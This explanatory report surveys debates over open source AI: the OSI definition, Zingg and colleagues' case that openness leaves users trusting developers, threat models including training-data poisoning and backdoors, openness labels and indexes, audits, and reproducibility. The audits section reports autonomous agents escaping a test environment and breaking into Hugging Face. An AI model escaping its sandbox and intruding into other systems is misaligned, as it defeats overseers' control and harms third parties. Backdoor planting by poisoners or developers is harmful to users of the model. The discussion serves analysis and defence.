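Brock would rather apply separate standards to software, data and models. The OSI treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or does not. That suits a regulator who needs a yes or no, but it doesn't show an auditor whether the training data can be inspected. Anyone can search Olmo's training data, while a medical model trained entirely on private records could carry the same label with only a description of its data. During the drafting of the OSI's definition, Shuji Sado, who has long promoted open source in Japan,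 suggested two tiers because he thought it unfair for models built on complete public datasets to share a name with models whose developers disclose the minimum. He later endorsed version 1.0, which had no tiers.

### Whether weights alone are enough

Some people think the OSAID asks for too much, an objection summarised in Maffulli's (2025) slide presentation, *What is Open Source AI*. They point out that people have made thousands of new models, with new capabilities, from Meta's Llama without its training code or data-processing code. They also argue that the definition is out of touch with practice because none of the leading commercial releases meets it.

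The objection is awkward for the OSI because it follows from the OSI's own reasoning. If developers need not publish their data because people do not usually modify a model through it, they could withhold much of the training code for the same reason. The Llama derivatives show that people can add to a model with its weights alone, but not that they can trace a fault to its cause. An exception for weights would not have made Llama open source either, since Maffulli also objected to its licence.

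The OSI repeated its case against releasing only a model's weights in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (August 2026). When a developer withholds both code and data, everyone who builds on the model inherits decisions they cannot see. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a mistake in one of them could spread widely. The OSI adds that people have reason for mistrust when they don't know what a developer has withheld or why, and that without the withheld materials they "may be unable to fully audit, adapt, improve, or secure AI systems".

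### Auditing and trust

On its main page about open source AI, the OSI promises "information essential for auditing systems". In its FAQ, the OSI writes that the definition "does not specifically guide or enforce ethical, trustworthy, or responsible AI development practices". It adds that the definition doesn't prevent developers from following such practices, and calls regulating those practices a separate conversation.

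The two statements are consistent, because the first is about auditability and the second offers no guarantee of trustworthiness. A careless developer could satisfy every clause of the definition and still release a dangerous model, but the published code, weights and data information would help others discover how dangerous it was.

But the claim about auditing is too broad. The main page also says that open source AI "ensures accountability and transparency of data sources", and the OSI's 2025 conference report lists checks that the definition makes possible for people who build on a model. These include checks for bias, copyright problems and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. If the data are open, public or obtainable, an auditor can at least try to obtain and inspect them. If they are unshareable, the auditor has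 only the developer's description. That description might reveal that strangers could contribute to the dataset, which would be a useful warning, but someone has to search the data to find the planted examples.

Even when the developer withholds data, the definition improves on weights alone, because the auditor learns what kind of data was withheld and why, and gets the code that processed it. But the OSI's warning that users of open-weight models may be unable to audit them fully also applies to a model that meets its definition and was trained on private records. The OSI comes close to conceding this in its FAQ. It acknowledges that some people want all the data for reproducibility, transparency and security, and replies that requiring it would leave open source AI with only a tiny niche. It does not say that a description serves those purposes equally well.

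### Plans for a new version

The Open Source Initiative's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) called version 1.0 of the definition "a conversation starter" and said the OSI would collect the major issues during 2025 and fix them by the fourth quarter of 2026. Kuhn had meanwhile announced that he would run for the OSI's board on a promise to repeal the definition.

Maffulli left in October 2025, and the Open Source Initiative (2026) appointed Duane O'Brien as his successor in April. The job advertisement had listed "the next version" of the AI definition among the initiatives the new director would have to build consensus around. FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) reported that O'Brien was taking over a community still worried about the definition and the previous year's messy board election.

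In October 2026 the OSI began holding small meetings about the definition's future, including some in Raleigh and Barcelona. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) says the meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. That may make company lawyers more candid than they were in 2024, when volunteers voted under their initials on a public spreadsheet. On 1 December 2026 the OSI's website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.

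## The case that openness does not remove the need to trust the developer

The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative both assume that people can check a model better when they can see more of it. In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues, four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, argued that users still have to trust a language model's developer to a significant degree, even if the developer publishes everything. ETH Zurich is also one of the institutions behind Apertus, the fully open Swiss model. Zingg and colleagues dispute claims like the one in *Apertus*, an announcement on the OSI's forum, that the model's transparency ensures "full reproducibility of the training process".

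### Four differences between software and models

Zingg and colleagues describe four ways models differ from open source software. They consider what users could do at best and leave aside how many would do it.

A user of open source software can rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. Doing the same with a language model would mean training it again. Few organisations can afford that, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the old ones even with the same data and pipeline. Researchers have proposed other provenance checks, but none is yet practical for the largest models. The user therefore cannot tell whether the published data and pipeline are the ones that produced the weights.

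Models are also harder to repair than other software. App stores and package managers can deliver a software patch within hours, but no established channel delivers updates to people who have downloaded a model, and an update may not fit if they have changed the weights. Cheap repairs, such as training the model a little further, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault better. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but too expensive to repeat for every fault. Even a retrained language model may produce something harmful when nothing was wrong with its data, because it composes new text.

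The third difference is who gets hurt. A security hole in a program mostly endangers the people who run it, who therefore have a reason to install the patch. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack on other people has no such reason, and the updates that honest users install do not protect the victims. The think tank CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* likewise warns against simply applying open source arguments to open-weight models, because developers cannot recall weights after release. This is a serious argument about releasing dangerous models, but it matters less to the clinic from the earlier example, which wants to know whether its own translation model drops the word "not".

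Finally, models are hard to interpret. Programmers write code for others to follow, and a reviewer can usually connect a passage of code to what the program does. Zingg and colleagues say that nobody can yet do this reliably with weights, and that even automated tools cannot inspect the largest models' training data in enough depth. They add that this difficulty may also hinder attackers, who cannot be sure in advance what their tampering will do.

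### Four kinds of attacker

Open source can help defend software against malicious users, outsiders who tamper with its supply chain, malicious insiders and dishonest vendors. Zingg and colleagues ask how far openness protects a model against the same four threats.

- **A malicious user** tries to make a finished model do harm through the text it receives. Openness can help researchers find weaknesses, but on balance it helps these attackers more, because developers can neither repair a model quickly nor withdraw the old version.
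- **An outside poisoner** plants bad material where developers gather training data, or passes off a tampered copy of a model as the original. Users can expose the false copy by comparing its fingerprint with the original's. Finding planted material in open data is much harder, since a few documents may be enough to create a backdoor.
- **A malicious insider** secretly alters the data, pipeline or weights at an honest company. The pipeline is mostly ordinary code, so outsiders can review it as they would any other program and may notice tampering there. They are less likely to notice it in the data or weights.
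- **A dishonest developer** releases a model that works against its users. Openness limits what such a developer can do unnoticed, but users cannot confirm that it published the real data and pipeline.

Openness therefore gives some protection against everyone except the malicious user, and most of it where the tampering is in code.

### What users must take on trust

For the dishonest developer, Zingg and colleagues compare closed models, fully open models and open source software. The table condenses their comparison.

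| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | The developer trained the model safely, hid nothing in it, serves the model it advertises and will not change it for the worse | The weights came from the published data and pipeline, the data hide no backdoor, and any closed models used in development were sound | In principle, little. In practice, that the code is complete, the build tools are sound and enough people have reviewed it |
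| What users can check | The model's answers, its benchmark scores, and signs that the developer has swapped it for another | All of that, plus the pipeline code, the data, the weights and, roughly, parts of the training | The code itself, its behaviour under test, and whether the program matches its source |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the model looking normal and pass any required tests | All of that, and hide the tampering from everyone who inspects the published files | Make malicious code look harmless, or hide it in complex logic or build tools |

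The fully open model does not match software, but it does better than the closed model in every row. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers knows that the developer has not replaced it since the last test. If the training data are public, the clinic can also check whether they contain the benchmark questions on which the developer advertises good scores.

Some of the best-known open releases were developed using closed models. Much of the maths and coding material used to post-train Nvidia's Nemotron consists of answers written by a language model, and Apertus's developers used a model to help score candidate answers. A model can inherit traits from another model it learns from, so users must also place some trust in the developers of those other models.

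Publishing training data also has drawbacks. Anyone can search the data for copyrighted or personal material, and developers who fear lawsuits may leave out good data, which can make the model worse. The European Union's AI Act relaxes some duties for open source models, so regulators may examine them less closely.

For these reasons, Zingg and colleagues recommend no single level of openness. They suggest that weights alone may be best for people who want to host and adapt a model, and that a closed model may suit people with little technical expertise. The second suggestion assumes that such people gain little when others inspect an open model. But most users of free software don't read its source and rely on the people who do, so the suggestion is sound only if outside experts seldom find much in open models.

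### Power over open models

*Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, makes the broader objection that openness leaves power over AI with a few large companies. Whittaker, who is president of the messaging service Signal, explains in the interview *Open Source* (2026) that even open AI requires huge amounts of data, labour and computing infrastructure, which a published model does not supply. The largest companies also keep their distribution networks, economies of scale and influence over tools and standards. Whittaker calls the belief that AI inherits the virtues of open source software "narrative arbitrage".

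This argument, like Stallman's, is mainly about power, but it also affects trust. Programmers who lose confidence in a free program's developer can take the source code and continue on their own, but the clinic cannot do this with a large model and may have to wait for the developer's next version. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that control over what to open, when and on what conditions is a form of power. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a company can stop releasing models or tighten its licences at any time. They want public institutions to provide the computing power, data and long-term maintenance that open models need.

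Whittaker still considers it useful to run a model privately or examine its dataset, and Signal uses a small open source model to blur faces in photographs. She calls openness "the floor" for software that people depend on, and doubts that Signal could be trustworthy if outsiders could not scrutinise its code. *AI and the Commons* (2024), by the European group Open Future, agrees with the three critics' diagnosis but considers openness worth preserving, alongside public investment in computing and shared datasets.

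The figures on concentration are mixed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. Among open models, however, American companies have lost much of their lead. According to Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, they once accounted for well over half of downloads. Hobbyists and other unaffiliated developers then took over much of the work, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have risen quickly since early 2025. Users now have more suppliers to choose from, but downloads do not measure who can afford to train a large model. A clinic that moves from an American company's model to a Chinese one also still depends on the new model's developer.

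### Audits instead of publication

Other researchers would base trust on independent audits, regardless of what a developer publishes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot judge from transparency alone how far to trust the most capable AI systems. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, and other details mean little without expert interpretation. Financial auditors handle similar problems by examining a company's private records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can use. AI auditors would likewise have privileged access, including to the model's internals, the training process, the company's governance records and interviews with its staff.

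Even the fullest release would lack some of this evidence. Weights, data and code do not show how well a company protects its users' data, or whether managers pressed the safety team to approve a model early. For the model itself, though, a fully open release gives everyone most of the materials an auditor needs. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only question a model learn much less than those who also have its weights, code, data and documentation. Brundage and colleagues wrote about closed models and say that only part of their proposal is relevant to open ones.

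Current audits do not remove the need to trust the developer either. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, relies more heavily on information from the company than the others do.

An external auditor's access can be narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information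 from their report. Such an investigation may still uncover a great deal, but the company decides much of what the auditors see. An auditor of a fully open model can continue investigating without anyone's permission.

Zingg and colleagues note that even a government auditor with access to the weights, data and pipeline may be unable to confirm that the weights came from that data and pipeline. The auditor could then spend part of the audit examining data or code that the developer never used.

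### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of openness can reply that a developer who publishes everything is more likely to get caught cheating, and so has more reason to be honest. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this works when cheating is so hard to detect. A software developer hesitates to ship a program that does not match its source because anyone can rebuild the program and compare the two. Developers have less to fear if nobody can make that comparison. Even if someone found a backdoor in a model's training data, the developer could say that a stranger had planted it on a website the company copied.

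This is a strong answer for now, but people can keep copies of published files for decades. A dishonest developer therefore has to worry about detection methods that nobody has invented yet. Wheeler's test for corrupt compilers came 25 years after Thompson's lecture, and investigators could still apply it to old compilers if they had kept the executables and source.

A second reply is that partial checks are better than none. Zingg and colleagues worry that such checks give people a false sense of security, but stating exactly what a check has shown would address that worry better than skipping the check. Their comparison also focuses on developers who lie, whereas nobody deliberately hid the bad translations in the clinic's model. Finding them in the published data would suggest a likely cause, even without proof that the weights came from exactly those data.

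The sceptics' case may also weaken as tools improve. Zingg and colleagues limit their conclusions to present models and methods. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, have already released a small model that lets outsiders check every pretraining step bit for bit, though training it this way cost about five times as much. Another proposal is to train models inside secure hardware that signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would then have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the developer's word. But the public could verify the record only if the developer had published all three, so Zingg and colleagues count such verification as a benefit specific to open models. If the method becomes practical for large models, publishing the data will be considerably more useful than it is today.

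### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on five questions of fact.

1. **Do models called open meet the criteria?** If most do not, arguments about fully open models apply to few of the models people use.
2. **Can outsiders rebuild a published model, or otherwise check where its weights came from?** The sceptics' case is strongest here. A practical provenance check for large models would remove much of it.
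3. **What have people found in published training data?** Supporters of open data expect searches to reveal faults that a description would miss. The sceptics expect the most dangerous material to escape notice.
4. **What does access to the weights reveal?** If auditors with privileged access to closed models find as much as the public finds in open ones, publication matters less for auditing.
5. **Does anyone look, and can they fix what they find?** A repair helps the clinic only if it reaches the copy on its computers.

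## Whether models called open meet the criteria

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, called it "open-weight" in the headline and "open-source" in the first sentence. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models. In October Meta published the weights of a more capable model, Muse Spark Open, under its own licence, which restricts commercial use. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion run by a European conference on open source law, treats that licence as a new test case. A company can't tell from the word "open" whether it may build a product on a model, or whether anyone can inspect the training data.

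### Labels and classes

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved four labels for AI releases:

- *Weights Available AI* comes with its weights and the code to run it, under a licence that restricts some uses.
- *Open Weights AI* comes with the same files under an open source licence.
- *Open Source AI* adds the training code and the training data, but the developer may describe any data that it cannot legally or technically share.
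- *Open Source AI with Open Data* adds the training code and all the training data, without exceptions.

Muse Spark Open fits the first label and Muse Glimmer the second. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the labels, says the criteria for Open Source AI broadly follow the OSAID but allow fewer exceptions for withheld data. A developer that kept its data secret only to stay ahead of competitors might satisfy the text of the OSAID by describing the data well enough, but could not use the G7's label. The labels are not binding, and developers apply them to their own models.

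*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release into 17 components and sorts models into three classes. The table lists what each class requires.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III. Open Model | The model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short summaries of the model and its data (a model card and a data card) |
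| II. Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, and the evaluation code and data |
| I. Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints |

Each required component needs an open licence, except the training datasets, which may have any licence or none. If a developer puts a restrictive licence on the weights, the model gets no class, however much else is public. White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated score because developers can see from a class which components to add.

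The classes do not match the OSAID's requirements. A medical model trained on private records could meet the OSAID but could not rise above Class II, because Class I requires releasing the datasets. A Class II model could also fail the OSAID by omitting its data-processing code, which the framework requires only for Class I.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends the framework for judging whether an AI system is open enough to count as a digital public good. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which grants that status to open software, data and content that serve development goals, had not yet recognised any AI system.

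### Two indexes

A small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs the European Open Source AI Index. It grades models on 14 dimensions, including training datasets, documentation, licences and means of access, and publishes its data so that others can correct them. The index grew out of a 2023 project that soon covered more than 50 models (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025).

The European Open Source AI Index team often disagrees with how developers market their models. In August 2025 it accused the privacy company Proton of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant, Lumo. It also judged that OpenGPT-X, a German project, fell short of its own claims, and that Mistral 3 was useful for controlling data locally but set no new standard for openness. It praised YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, as highly open. The team chose which models to write about, so these verdicts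 don't show how often developers overstate openness.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how much they disclose, whether or not they release weights. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use.

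Seven companies submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then clarify or correct their disclosures, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the process.

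The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop may come from a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when approached also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent.

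The five open-weight developers in the index disclosed more than the eight closed ones, averaging about 50 points against about 35. IBM accounts for most of that gap with a score of 95, the highest in the index's history. The other four averaged just under 40. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

The open-weight developers also scored higher on the properties of their training data, but mainly because of IBM. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access, and whether outsiders could replicate the data. IBM satisfied all five. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each satisfied one by disclosing the size, and AI21 Labs satisfied none. Writer, an American company that keeps its weights closed, satisfied two, and the other seven closed developers satisfied none.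 The clinic would therefore learn more about training data from Writer than from four of the five open-weight developers.

The index excludes nonprofits and universities, including Ai2 and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, so it probably understates how open the most open developers are. But *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) found the same pattern in 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023. Their weights were about as likely to be open as closed, but most of the training data and safety evaluations were closed.

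### Five releases compared

The table shows, for each of five releases, whether anyone can download the weights, whether the release meets the OSAID, and whether it meets the FSF's draft criteria. Neither organisation has ruled on these models, so the verdicts are inferred from their published positions.

| Release | What is missing | Weights | OSAID | FSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | A free licence for much of the web text in the data | Pass | Should pass | Doubtful |
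| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss institutions) | A free licence for much of the web text in the data | Pass | Should pass | Doubtful |
| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | Training data that Nvidia has no right to redistribute | Pass | Depends on the licence and on how well Nvidia describes the missing data | Fail |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training data, a detailed description of them, and training code | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Training data, a detailed description of them, training code, and an unrestricted licence | Pass, with conditions | Fail | Fail |

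Zingg and colleagues class OLMo and Apertus 1.5 as fully open. Wan and colleagues found that of the 13 companies they examined, only IBM released the code for training its model. Artificial Analysis (2025), which keeps its own openness index, describes DeepSeek's newer V4 models as open-weight.

All five models in the table pass the weights test, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. The OSAID separates the first two releases from the last two. The FSF's criteria might exclude all five, but for different reasons. Even if the FSF called Olmo 3 nonfree, the clinic could still search its training text for bad translations, which it could not do with DeepSeek-R1 because that model's training text was not released.

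A developer could satisfy the FSF by training only on freely licensed text, such as the collection from Pleias, whose February 2026 version holds about 2.27 trillion tokens. Participants in the EOLE discussion that cites this figure ask whether anyone has done *post-training* with such sources alone.

The Model Openness Framework gives a different ranking again. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* records that DeepSeek-R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025. Llama 4 would get no class because of its licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, and Llama 4 keeps that limit. The difference matters to a company that wants to build on the models, but an auditor would find much the same files missing from both.

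DeepSeek-R1 earned a class that requires a data card, although Wan and colleagues credited DeepSeek with disclosing only the size of its data. The framework requires developers to publish a card but only recommends what it should contain, so a card with very little detail may be enough.

### Data that are only partly open

Nvidia says that it releases the Nemotron 3 training data for which it holds redistribution rights. Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer publishes a large portion of them, and explain that some developers publish most but not all of their data so that they can also train on proprietary material. But the share published is a poor measure of what an auditor misses. Developers pay for proprietary data because high-quality data improve the model, so a small withheld portion could influence the model more than its size suggests.

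Other developers publish web links, which avoid the legal and storage problems of hosting a copy, but the linked data can later change or disappear. Zingg and colleagues cite RedPajama, an open dataset whose collection of books was taken down, and Finnish news collections whose licence changed. A model that is fully open at release can therefore become less open through no action of its developer. Publishing a fingerprint of each page would at least let an auditor detect that the text had changed, though not recover the original. Zingg and colleagues still accept a list of links as open data if outsiders can largely reconstruct the original pool from it, but not if the developer trained on a filtered selection and never released that selection.

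The third partial case is data that another model generated. The developer can publish every generated answer and explain how it produced them, and Zingg and colleagues would call such data open even if the generating model is closed. An auditor can read the answers but cannot examine the closed model that wrote them, and that model's traits may carry over to a model trained on its answers. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which other models their own depended on. Using generated data can also raise legal problems because, as White and colleagues point out, some developers forbid customers to train other models on their model's output.

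### Why developers overstate or limit openness

Calling a model open improves its developer's reputation. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes how developers can gain that reputation through selective disclosure, without allowing anyone to reproduce the model or hold them to account. Not all overstatement of openness is deliberate, however. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, and they think many developers don't realise that software licences were written for code and are poorly suited to model weights.

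Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that a developer may have good reasons to withhold components, such as privacy or competition. They object to vague claims and ask developers to state which components they are sharing. That seems a fair standard. Nvidia could meet it by listing what it left out of the Nemotron data, without giving up any trade secrets.

Developers who publish their training data take on more legal risk than those who keep it secret. Anyone can find copyrighted books in a published dataset, but a plaintiff would have much more trouble proving that a developer with a secret dataset used them. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. They add that a government or other influential user may attract closer scrutiny to an open dataset, which raises the risk further. Developers can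 filter out sensitive material or train a model not to repeat its data word for word, but nobody knows whether a court would consider that enough.

Wan and colleagues also think copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but they note that lawsuits cannot explain why companies in the same position behave so differently. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Customers may explain some of the difference, since the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Those businesses take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product, so they have more reason to ask about its data. A clinic, or a group of hospitals buying together, may get answers that individual users would not.

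### The EU AI Act's lighter duties

The European Union's AI Act gives developers another reason to call a model open source. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

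Open source models are exempt from the first two duties, which *MusGO* (2025), a framework for rating music models, lists as points (a) and (b). For a model to qualify, its developer must release it under a free and open source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

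Researchers at the European Open Source AI Index warned that the Act left openness so vague that a company might put an open source licence on one component and claim the exemption for the whole model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly addressed this by excluding licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's 700-million-user limit would therefore rule out Llama.

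But the exemption requires neither the training data nor the training code, so it is much closer to the weights test than to the OSAID. Providers must still publish a summary of the training content, though Wolters Kluwer considers this less strict than the OSAID's data information requirement. When the EU's AI Office presented a template for the summary in January 2025, people in the OSI's community complained that it required too little detail.

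The developer of an open-weight model may be exempt from giving those who build on it the documentation that a closed competitor would have to provide. A company adapting such a model for clinical use can run its own tests on the weights, but those tests won't show which languages or medical subjects the developer covered in training.

### What the clinic can learn from a label, a licence or a score

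A licence such as Apache 2.0 gives the clinic legal permission to change its translation model and share the repaired version with other clinics, but it doesn't describe how the developer trained the model. One of the G7's labels is more informative because it specifies the files that should come with the model, so the clinic can check whether they are there.

A total score needs more care because the transparency index rates each company on one main model. For Mistral that was the closed Medium 3, so its low score does not cover the open-weight models it also releases. Some points also mean less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues give credit to a company that admits it lacks a piece of information and names whoever has it, and they ask only whether some third party can access the training data, not whether the public can. The clinic would do better to ignore the total, look up the entries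 on training data, and then try to open the dataset.

These frameworks and indexes record what a developer has published or disclosed. They do not test whether the developer used the published files to make the model, even if the dataset can be opened.

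## Whether a published model can be rebuilt and its origin checked

To find out whether a developer really made a model from the files it published, somebody has to repeat at least part of the work. Researchers use the word "reproducible" for three different achievements:

- **Repeating an evaluation** means running the published model on the same test again and getting the same score.
- **Retraining** means following the published recipe from the beginning and getting a model of similar quality.
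- **Bitwise reproducibility** means getting exactly the same result, bit for bit, when a computation is repeated on different hardware.

A model would have the equivalent of a reproducible build only if retraining it produced an identical copy, bit for bit. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a small project that compares small language models with data on brain activity, shows how much more work it takes to retrain a model than to check published results. Anyone can recompute the paper's statistics in minutes on an ordinary processor. Scoring the models again requires a GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train and run most models. Retraining one of them takes 10 to 11 hours on a GPU, plus up to six hours to prepare the text, and the results are not identical from one device to another.

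### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. If it added the small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

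Real chips keep more digits, but training involves a huge number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts. Different chips split the sums differently, so their results can differ in the last digit. That difference can grow because every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Donaghy and colleagues describe other causes besides rounding order. Some chips multiply two numbers and add a third with a single rounding, while others round twice. Some chips also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. Chips from different makers produce different random numbers from the same seed, the starting number that is supposed to determine them. Changing the number of GPUs can change the order in which the model processes its training text.

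Standard software has a "deterministic" mode that makes a computation repeat exactly on the same machine, but it doesn't help an outsider with a different machine. Gensyn, the company that made Open-1B, notes in its documentation that Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips will still give different outputs from each other in that mode.

### Whether evaluation results repeat

Average scores repeat well even when individual answers do not. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a small model on the same test items with two different Nvidia GPUs. In the main tests, about 58 percent of the model's outputs differed between the two, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine conclusions the study rechecked stayed the same. The comparison covered only one model on two closely related GPUs, and the study did not recheck ten other main results for that model.

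A model's answers vary less when a test asks it to choose between fixed options. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) repeated one set of measurements on Meta's Llama 3.1 and got the same result for 385 of 388 items. The other three were so close to tied that a tiny rounding difference could change the result. In another experiment, all 11,900 repeated items gave the same result.

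The same study used a copy of Llama from an unofficial mirror. The copy's weights matched the original bit for bit, but its chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model, was wrong and much too short. Comparing only the fingerprints of the weights would not have revealed the error.

In those two studies, researchers repeated their own measurements, whereas Donaghy and colleagues repeated Ai2's measurements of its published OLMo 2 1B model. When they used the same question format as Ai2, they reproduced its published scores, including exactly 26.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

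The clinic from the earlier examples can therefore check an advertised average score with some confidence, but a particular mistake is harder to reproduce. A model that drops the word "not" from a discharge letter may translate the same letter correctly on another hospital's computer, so a useful fault report has to record the exact text, settings and hardware.

Gensyn's tool for running finished models removes this variation too. Each run produces a "receipt" that anyone can use to repeat the run on other supported hardware and compare the outputs exactly. The tool handles models of up to 72 billion parameters, so exact repetition is much closer to everyday use in running models than in training them.

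None of this shows where a model came from, because a score measures only the weights, and the developer could have trained them on any data.

### How much retrained models differ

The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when only the seed changes. They used five sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's fully open model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each size nine more times with the same code, data and settings. Counting the originals, they had ten versions of each size, or 50 training runs in total.

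Models of the same size had similar scores, except for two of the largest, whose error spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more, so two models with equal scores can make quite different mistakes. The study measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and by the end of training the versions agreed at about 0.5. On a test with four options, if each model spreads its choices evenly, two versions would agree on 25 percent of the questions by chance, and a value of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 percent.

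Measures of gender bias also varied a lot from seed to seed. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests, rather than large differences between the models, explain the variation. Either way, an auditor who retrained a model once and measured its bias would learn little about the original's.

The models in this study are very small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues report that another group trained ten versions of a seven-billion-parameter model but kept the checkpoints private, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison at that size.

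Repeated training runs can differ even when the random seed is fixed. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which tests a way to train highly compressed models, fixed every seed and found that repeated runs differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit of prediction error. That difference is small for a stable run, but in some unstable runs, rounding order alone could decide whether training stalled.

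Changing the hardware may have little effect on average quality. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports training the same 500-million-parameter model on Nvidia GPUs and on a very different machine from the company Cerebras, and the scores on eight benchmarks differed by less than half a percent. But some of those benchmarks were too hard for the models. Both scored about 49 percent on WinoGrande, where each question has two options, and models that are guessing will score alike whatever their training data.

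These findings make ordinary retraining a poor way to check a model's origin. Suppose a group of hospitals retrained the clinic's model from its published data and got different weights. They could not tell from the difference whether the developer had secretly added a few hundred documents, because a new seed also changes the weights, and the effect of such a small addition could easily be lost among those changes. Retraining can still expose a gross lie, such as publishing a dataset that could never produce a model as good as the one released.

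Retraining is more useful for finding the cause of a fault. The hospitals could train several models with the suspicious batch of translations and several without it. If only the first group dropped the word "not", the batch would be the likely cause, even without proof that the developer used it in the published model.

### Rebuilding an open model in practice

Training a small model has become cheap. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how one person, working in the evenings, trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens. The final run took 43 hours on eight rented GPUs. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that rule, a run the size of OLMo 2 1B, which Ai2 trained on four trillion tokens, would cost about $16,000, which a university could afford. Training a model with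 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would cost about $4 million, more than most auditors could afford.

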